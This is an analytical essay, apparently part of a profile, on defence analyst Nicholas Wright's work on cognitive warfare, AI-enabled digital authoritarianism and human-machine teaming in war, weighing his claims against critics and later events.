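Wright blames much of the problem on a market failure. Companies spent about $84 billion on social media advertising in 2019, and that money paid for tools to find a particular audience and work out what will influence it. A hostile state can use the same tools. Defending people earns little, so companies treat it as a cost. Wright notes that in 2021 almost anyone could still use Facebook's advertising service to target US military personnel.

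His response has three parts, which he calls detect, defend, and democratic compatibility:

- **Detect:** build teams of people and AI that can spot both coordinated campaigns and individual fakes, and watch for longer-term risks such as Chinese control of TikTok, which 48% of American adults under 30 were using.
- **Defend:** give troops and families more support at stressful times, such as a move to a new posting, along with better privacy tools. Keep their personal data in separate stores, so that one theft doesn't expose everything.
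- **Democratic compatibility:** keep the laws that restrict military involvement in civilian life, even though they leave a gap between foreign and domestic threats that an enemy can exploit.

In the third part of the report, Wright goes beyond requesting new capabilities and warns that witch-hunts and demands for political uniformity would help the enemy. He also thinks it right that the military can't monitor people's personal devices at home. But he doesn't fully resolve the conflict between this part and the first. Detecting a campaign aimed at soldiers' families requires looking at what those families see online, and keeping data in separate stores makes it harder to notice a pattern across them.

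Wright underestimated deepfakes, the realistic fake images, video and audio that AI can generate. He expected that nobody would soon mass-produce convincing ones without a technological leap, because a good fake needed a lot of material about its subject. That leap came quickly, and by 2023 commercial services could copy a voice from about a minute of speech. His broader argument has held up better. He argued that a fake does little on its own and becomes dangerous when someone combines it with personal data and a good idea of what will upset the target.

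There is little sign that the report changed military doctrine. Davitch (2026), an Air Force colonel who teaches at the National Defense University, wrote in September 2026 that the defensive side of cognitive warfare "remains doctrinally undefined". The US government has restricted TikTok, but the Army banned it from government phones in 2019, before Wright wrote the report, and Congress had many reasons besides the report to extend the ban to federal agencies in 2022.

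### Posts and other clients

Wright's biographies often list several institutions at once, which can make it seem that he had several jobs. They rarely date the posts, but comparing the biographies narrows the dates down.

| Institution | Title | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| UCL | Honorary senior research fellow | Current in 2025 |
| Georgetown University | Affiliated scholar | By July 2021, current in 2025 |
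| New America, a Washington think tank | Cybersecurity fellow | Current in July 2021, since ended |
| CSIS | Adjunct fellow (non-resident) | By January 2025 |
| INSS, National Defense University | Non-resident fellow, cognitive technology | Not in his June 2025 biography, listed after *Warhead* came out |
| Changing Character of War Centre, Oxford | Researcher, with no formal title given | Not in his June 2025 biography, listed after *Warhead* came out |

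An honorary or affiliated post at a university usually comes with library access, colleagues and the right to use the university's name, but no salary. Non-resident fellows at think tanks normally work elsewhere and contribute an occasional paper or talk, sometimes for a fee. These posts show that the institutions value their association with Wright, but not that they employ him or have checked what he writes for someone else.

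He also advises the German software company SAP on AI, according to CSIS. His biographical notes don't say when this began, what he does or whether SAP pays him.

Details of his British work are similarly scarce. New America lists the UK government among his clients, and INSS adds that he has led "Track 1.5" dialogues with the Cabinet Office, the White House and the Australian prime minister's office. In these dialogues, officials and outside experts meet informally so that both can speak more freely than in a negotiation. Such meetings seldom leave a public record, and the New America and INSS notes give no dates or topics.

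### Influence and independence

The Changing Character of War Centre's *Dr Nicholas Wright* describes him as an "advisor to the Pentagon Joint Staff", which is fair if it means that he writes and speaks for one of its offices. It doesn't mean that he advises the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in person. SMA has sponsored his reports from 2017 to 2025, so its staff presumably find them useful, and COMPASS shows that his words reached another part of the Pentagon. General James Rainey, the head of Army Futures Command, wrote a foreword to *Human, Machine, War*. None of this identifies a decision that officials would have made differently without him. The influence of advice is rarely documented, particularly when some of the advice is private, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that he had no effect.

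His independence is a more serious concern, because the Joint Staff sponsors his work and he advises it on how to change. Wright thanks Veazie for comments on the 2021 and 2025 reports, and thanks NSI staff who work on SMA projects. Those readers know the subject well, but they are not anonymous, disinterested reviewers. An adviser who wants another commission has some reason to find problems that the sponsor can solve. Wright's defence of legal limits on the military suggests that he doesn't just tell it what it wants to hear, though he rarely questions whether the United States should try to influence other countries.

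Wright's role at SAP raises a separate question because the company sells software to governments and the US Army uses its products. His June 2025 conference biography mentions the role, but the author's note in his January 2025 deterrence report does not. He may not have started by then. Because he recommends AI-based methods to Strategic Command in that report, a dated statement of his paid work would help readers judge it.

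## Work on AI, political systems and future war

Wright moved from brain research to AI, a field that uses some of the same ideas. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards and punishments, using prediction errors much like those he had applied to diplomacy. One of his examples of modern AI is a program that learned Atari games this way in 2015, from little more than the pixels on the screen and the score. He had also spent several years writing about how states influence people, and in 2018 he combined that subject with AI.

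The result was an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that July. Wright (2018), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order*, said that most people worried either about a superhuman AI escaping control or about machines taking jobs. He thought they were missing a third danger, which was that AI could make dictatorship competitive again. His argument has four steps:

1. AI makes it much cheaper to watch people and predict what they will do.
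2. A government can therefore control its citizens without choking the economy, so a large country can grow rich without freeing them.
3. This gives liberal democracy its first plausible rival since the end of the Cold War.
4. The rival systems compete for influence over swing states, which are countries whose political systems and alignment are still open to outside pressure.

Wright describes a new system he calls digital authoritarianism, in which a government uses digital technology, including AI, to monitor, understand and control its citizens.

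Wright presented the essay to SMA that autumn, according to NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018). In December SMA issued a white paper that he edited, with chapters by outside specialists such as Odell (2018), who studies Chinese foreign policy. In October 2019 Air University Press published the book version, *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues (2019). Wright wrote the first four of its 27 chapters. Another 24 contributors wrote the rest, which cover China, Russia and military AI and end with short stories and essays on science fiction. To his credit, Wright included people who disagreed with him, and the book contains some of the best objections to his essay.

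### Cheap surveillance and prediction

Earlier dictatorships had to choose between blocking information, which hurts business, and letting it flow, which helps opponents organise. Wright thinks AI reduces this problem by making censorship selective. China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, already let through much of what engineers and traders needed while blocking political discussion.

Prediction is the more novel part. Amazon sees only some of what a person does, but a government can combine data from phones and cameras with tax, medical and criminal records. In the book, Wright explains that the official records act as labels. A program can compare phone data from people the tax office has caught cheating with data from people it has cleared, learn which habits go with cheating, and then score everyone else. Wright mentions a Chinese lender, Smart Finance, that used typing speed and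 battery charge to judge whether borrowers would repay.

Wright compares this to using AI to find disease in people who have no symptoms yet. Doctors know that even an accurate test for a rare disease can flag mostly healthy people. As an invented example, suppose 100 people in a city of a million are organising against the government, and a program catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 organisers and 9,999 other people, so about 99% of the people it flags are innocent. A doctor would run a second test, but police would need a lot of officers to do the equivalent. Control is cheap only if the government is willing to punish innocent people. The authorities in Xinjiang, who combined many kinds of data on the Uighur minority and sent huge numbers of people to camps, apparently were willing to do so.

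The essay also claims that people who know a system is judging them will act like loyal citizens, and that acting loyal will gradually change what they believe. Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* quotes Wright saying that controlling people's behaviour will "fundamentally affect how they think". Psychologists have found that actions can change attitudes, but his political examples are weak. He cites American prisoners in the Korean War, whom the Chinese pressed to argue for communism, but only 21 of the thousands of prisoners refused to go home. He also cites the self-censorship produced by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, but in 1989 it became clear that many East Germans had kept quiet for decades without ever being persuaded.

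Shazeda Ahmed's chapter covers social credit, which the essay described as a scheme to give every citizen an integrated grade. Ahmed studied it in China and found much more modest projects. In Suzhou, residents started with 100 points and could reach 200 by giving blood or volunteering. A low score mostly meant missing out on perks. Fuzhou's version let people rent umbrellas without a deposit. These projects used little or no AI, and officials complained that departments would not share their data. In one survey, 81% of mayors thought it would take about ten more years for such a system to work fully. As of 2025, China still had no single national score.

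Wright overestimated how far China had got, but he was more careful about the technology. In his chapters, he wrote that AI in 2018 needed huge labelled datasets and was bad at understanding context, so any surveillance system would need many human workers for years. General-purpose models have since weakened both limits because they can read messages and describe images without special training for each task. His claim that AI makes surveillance cheaper is therefore more convincing now than when he made it.

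### Wealth without freedom

Wright argues that for decades no large industrial country had become rich without accepting liberal democracy. He defines "rich" by income per person, not the size of the economy, and sets aside Singapore because it is a tiny city-state. AI might change this by letting information flow to businesses and by improving economic planning. His point about planning relies on Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who argued that planners with enough data could predict market forces.

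Control still appears to be expensive. By Wright's own figures, China spent at least $196 billion on internal security in 2017, up 12% in a year. He uses this to show that China can afford a surveillance state, but James Lewis, then at CSIS, argued in his chapter of the 2019 book that a stable government would not need to spend so much. Lewis also expected Chinese innovation to slow relative to America's as Xi Jinping tightened party control over companies, and noted that China still depended on foreigners for advanced chips.

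Lewis also rejects the common idea that China has more data to train AI on. By his estimate, Facebook, Google and other American companies had access to twice as much data as Chinese companies, because they served the whole world while distrust of China kept many foreigners away from Chinese services. Wright agrees in his chapter that China does not have more users. He thinks China's advantage comes from combining company data with government records, which helps a state watch its citizens but doesn't obviously make them richer.

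Wright's claim was about income, so none of this settles it. According to World Bank figures, income per person in China in 2024 was about a sixth of the American level. China became a world leader in technologies such as mobile payments without liberalising, but it has not yet become rich in Wright's sense.

### Can a dictator trust the data?

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that AI may make dictators worse at governing. Every government needs to find out whether its policies work. Democracies learn this from elections, newspapers and protests, even when these work badly. Autocracies suppress most of these sources, so their leaders are tempted to use data instead, and the data may reflect the leaders' own assumptions back at them.

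In an invented example, two districts have equal numbers of dissidents. Police send 60% of their officers to the first district because they distrust its residents, and so make 60% of their arrests there. A program trained on the arrest records then recommends sending 60% of officers there again. The prediction looks accurate every year, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Residents of a democracy can complain, sue or vote, but in an autocracy complaining is a serious risk, and software may delete the complaint before any official reads it.

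Farrell and colleagues also use a case in which the decisive step did not involve AI. Xi called his campaign against rural poverty a triumph of smart technology, but some officials had met their targets by moving poor villagers into city apartments, where they became poor again. Better analysis would not have helped, because the officials were gaming the numbers.

I find this persuasive as an account of why digital authoritarianism may govern badly.

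This criticism is less damaging to Wright's argument, because he never said the system had to work in the long run. Fascism and communism lasted for decades before they failed, and he thinks a plausible model is enough to start a contest. Events in China soon provided evidence for both sides. Surveillance did not prevent protests against the zero-COVID policy in several cities in November 2022, but police then used phone data to trace some of the protesters. The government dropped the policy within weeks.

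### The contest for swing states

Wright's evidence for the last step was a list of exports. Thailand and Vietnam had copied the Great Firewall's approach, Chinese experts had helped censors in Sri Lanka, and the Chinese company Yitu had sold facial-recognition cameras to Malaysian police. He told Axios that this was "not a new ideology" and that China was exporting "a system of control". The distinction is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with the Cold War, because communism attracted volunteers in countries that had never bought anything from Moscow.

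Buying the equipment also doesn't show that a country is moving towards China's political system. Kerley (2024), in *AI for Civil Society*, notes that governments of all political kinds now use AI tools, including video surveillance. Lewis adds that surveillance works in China because the Communist Party has powerful institutions to act on what it learns, and other governments can't import those. Jaclyn Kerr's chapter suggests that Russia's cheaper methods, such as vague laws and online propaganda, may be easier to copy.

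Democracy has done badly since 2018. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Overview Essay for Testing the Limits* (2026) cites a finding by V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, that autocracies outnumbered democracies in 2024 for the first time in more than 20 years. This fits Wright's forecast but provides little evidence about his explanation. In his chapters, he dates the end of the last democratic wave to about 2006, six years before the image-recognition breakthrough that he treats as the start of modern AI. So AI can't have started the decline, though it may help new autocrats stay in power.

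### Three kinds of regime and a strategy

The book turns the essay's two rival systems into three:

| Regime | Main example | How it uses digital technology |
|---|---|---|
| Digital authoritarian | China | Filters the internet, watches people closely and tries to combine state and company data |
| Digital hybrid | Russia | Holds restricted elections, monitors internet traffic and relies more on propaganda and selective prosecution than on blocking |
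| Digital democratic | United States | Uses much of the same technology, but courts, legislatures and the press limit what the state can do with it |

The hybrid category was useful in 2019 because it showed that a government could manipulate the internet without building a Great Firewall. Russia has since become a poor example of the category, because it blocked Facebook, Instagram and many independent news sites after invading Ukraine in 2022.

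Wright recommends that the United States keep its democracy healthy, compete for influence in swing states and international bodies, and push back against China and Russia without causing a spiral of fear. The last of these is the hardest to carry out because the more China's leaders depend on digital systems to keep order, the more tempting those systems become as targets. Wright suggests that if someone switched off the systems that govern a city like Chongqing during a crisis, Chinese leaders might take it as an attempt to overthrow them.

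In the book, Odell argues that Western observers wrongly assume China's repression at home makes it want to overturn the international order, when much of its foreign policy aims at economic growth. If that is right, treating relations with China as a contest between political systems could create some of the hostility that Wright wants to avoid.

### Rules for democracies

Wright (2020) gives more detail on the domestic part of the strategy in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds to support democracy abroad. He starts from the fact that surveillance can do good. Victorian Britain needed inspectors and statistics to protect factory workers and control disease, and it became more democratic at the same time. He asks how to get these benefits without building something a future autocrat could use.

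His main answer is to keep data in silos, though management consultants usually tell organisations to break them down. Wright thinks a tax office has no need for everyone's medical records, and that agencies should share data case by case, with permission. He warns against central storage by pointing to the US Office of Personnel Management, where Chinese hackers got intimate data on about 22 million people.

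Ahmed's research gives this proposal unexpected support, since Chinese officials complained about the kind of separation Wright recommends. But silos last only as long as a government wants them. Wright wrote in 2019 that liberal democracies were unlikely to allow the routine combination of their citizens' data. In March 2025 President Trump told agencies to share unclassified records more widely, in an executive order with "eliminating information silos" in its title. Such barriers are hard to defend because the order's stated aim, to stop waste and fraud, is reasonable.

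Wright also wants democracies to develop their own version of digital sovereignty, a term that China and Russia use to justify state control of the internet. In his version, an elected government can regulate foreign technology companies and decide where they may store sensitive data, while privacy law protects citizens from the government. He recommends long-term funding for technical experts in fragile democracies instead of short projects before elections.

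His final proposal concerns technical standards, which poorer countries often adopt because they can't afford to write their own. In 2019 an international body accepted a Chinese standard for smart street lights that included an option to add video cameras. Wright wants civil society groups to attend standards meetings and argue for privacy. He is careful not to exaggerate the threat, noting that in 2018 China ran fewer than 10% of the technical committees and working groups at the International Organization for Standardization.

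### Minds and machines in war

The central idea of *Human, Machine, War* (2025) is the Mind-Tech Nexus, the editors' name for the way human factors and technology interact and converge to shape competition and war. Wright and colleagues call their definition "deliberately broad". Their examples run from hand axes and stethoscopes to quantum computers, and it is hard to think of a military technology that falls outside it. The term is more useful as a reminder to people who buy weapons to consider the people who will use them. At an event the editors held on a new American command system, senior Air Force and Navy leaders agreed that the technology had received plenty of money and attention, but the people who must use it had not.

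The book's best illustration is the B-17, an American bomber of the Second World War. The switch for the landing gear was next to the switch for the flaps, and tired pilots sometimes used the wrong one. They often did this after touching down, and the plane dropped onto its belly. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist working for the Army Air Forces, identified the problem in 1943. His remedy was to put a small wheel on one control and a wedge on the other, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. The editors wrongly say that researchers discovered the problem after the war and that the mistake killed everyone on board. The correct account supports their point better because the fix was so cheap.

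Frank Hoffman, a defence analyst, reviewed the book enthusiastically in *Joint Force Quarterly* in July 2025. He thought the most powerful chapter was by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre and who warned that nobody knows what hazards will appear when armed forces connect many AI systems. Hoffman criticised Tim Grayson's chapter for putting the speed of decisions ahead of the quality of the information behind them, but liked the editors' advice to redesign whole processes instead of adding AI to existing ones. Hoffman came from the same community as the book's editors, having worked until 2024 at the National Defense University, which publishes the journal and employed one of them.

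### Will AI replace people?

The editors predict that AI "will rarely replace humans" but will change the character of work. They place tools on a scale from a hammer, which can't think, through dogs and horses to a human colleague, and expect AI to keep moving towards the colleague end. In a passage that Hoffman quotes, Wright says armed forces will need AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to act at the speed and scale that competition requires.

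In his foreword to the book, Lawrence Freedman describes an exception to the prediction. When missiles are on their way, he writes, only a machine can work out quickly enough what they might hit and which interceptors are available. By late 2026, AI agents can also write and test software with little supervision, so the prediction's "rarely" is already too strong for some tasks.

However, replacing people in a task is different from replacing them in a job. Freedman points out that a machine can help to plan a campaign but can't decide what would count as winning it. The editors cite a senior American official who remarked, early in the fight against Islamic State, that the United States could take many powerful military actions, but would lose far more than it gained if they drove away Turkey, its ally. An agent could list that risk, but a person still has to be responsible for the choice.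 The prediction is still reasonable for jobs that are mostly such decisions, and weaker for jobs made up of tasks that agents can already do.

The editors' comparison of drones with war elephants has held up better. An elephant was powerful because it could partly think for itself, but this also let the Romans frighten it into charging back through its own side. Wright and colleagues expect enemies to look for similar ways to turn semi-autonomous drones against their own side, though they are reassured that engineers can update software. Machines can also go wrong without an enemy's interference. In the 2019 book, Herbert Lin of Stanford University warned that people can easily use a machine-learning system in conditions unlike its training data, and may get no sign that they have done so.
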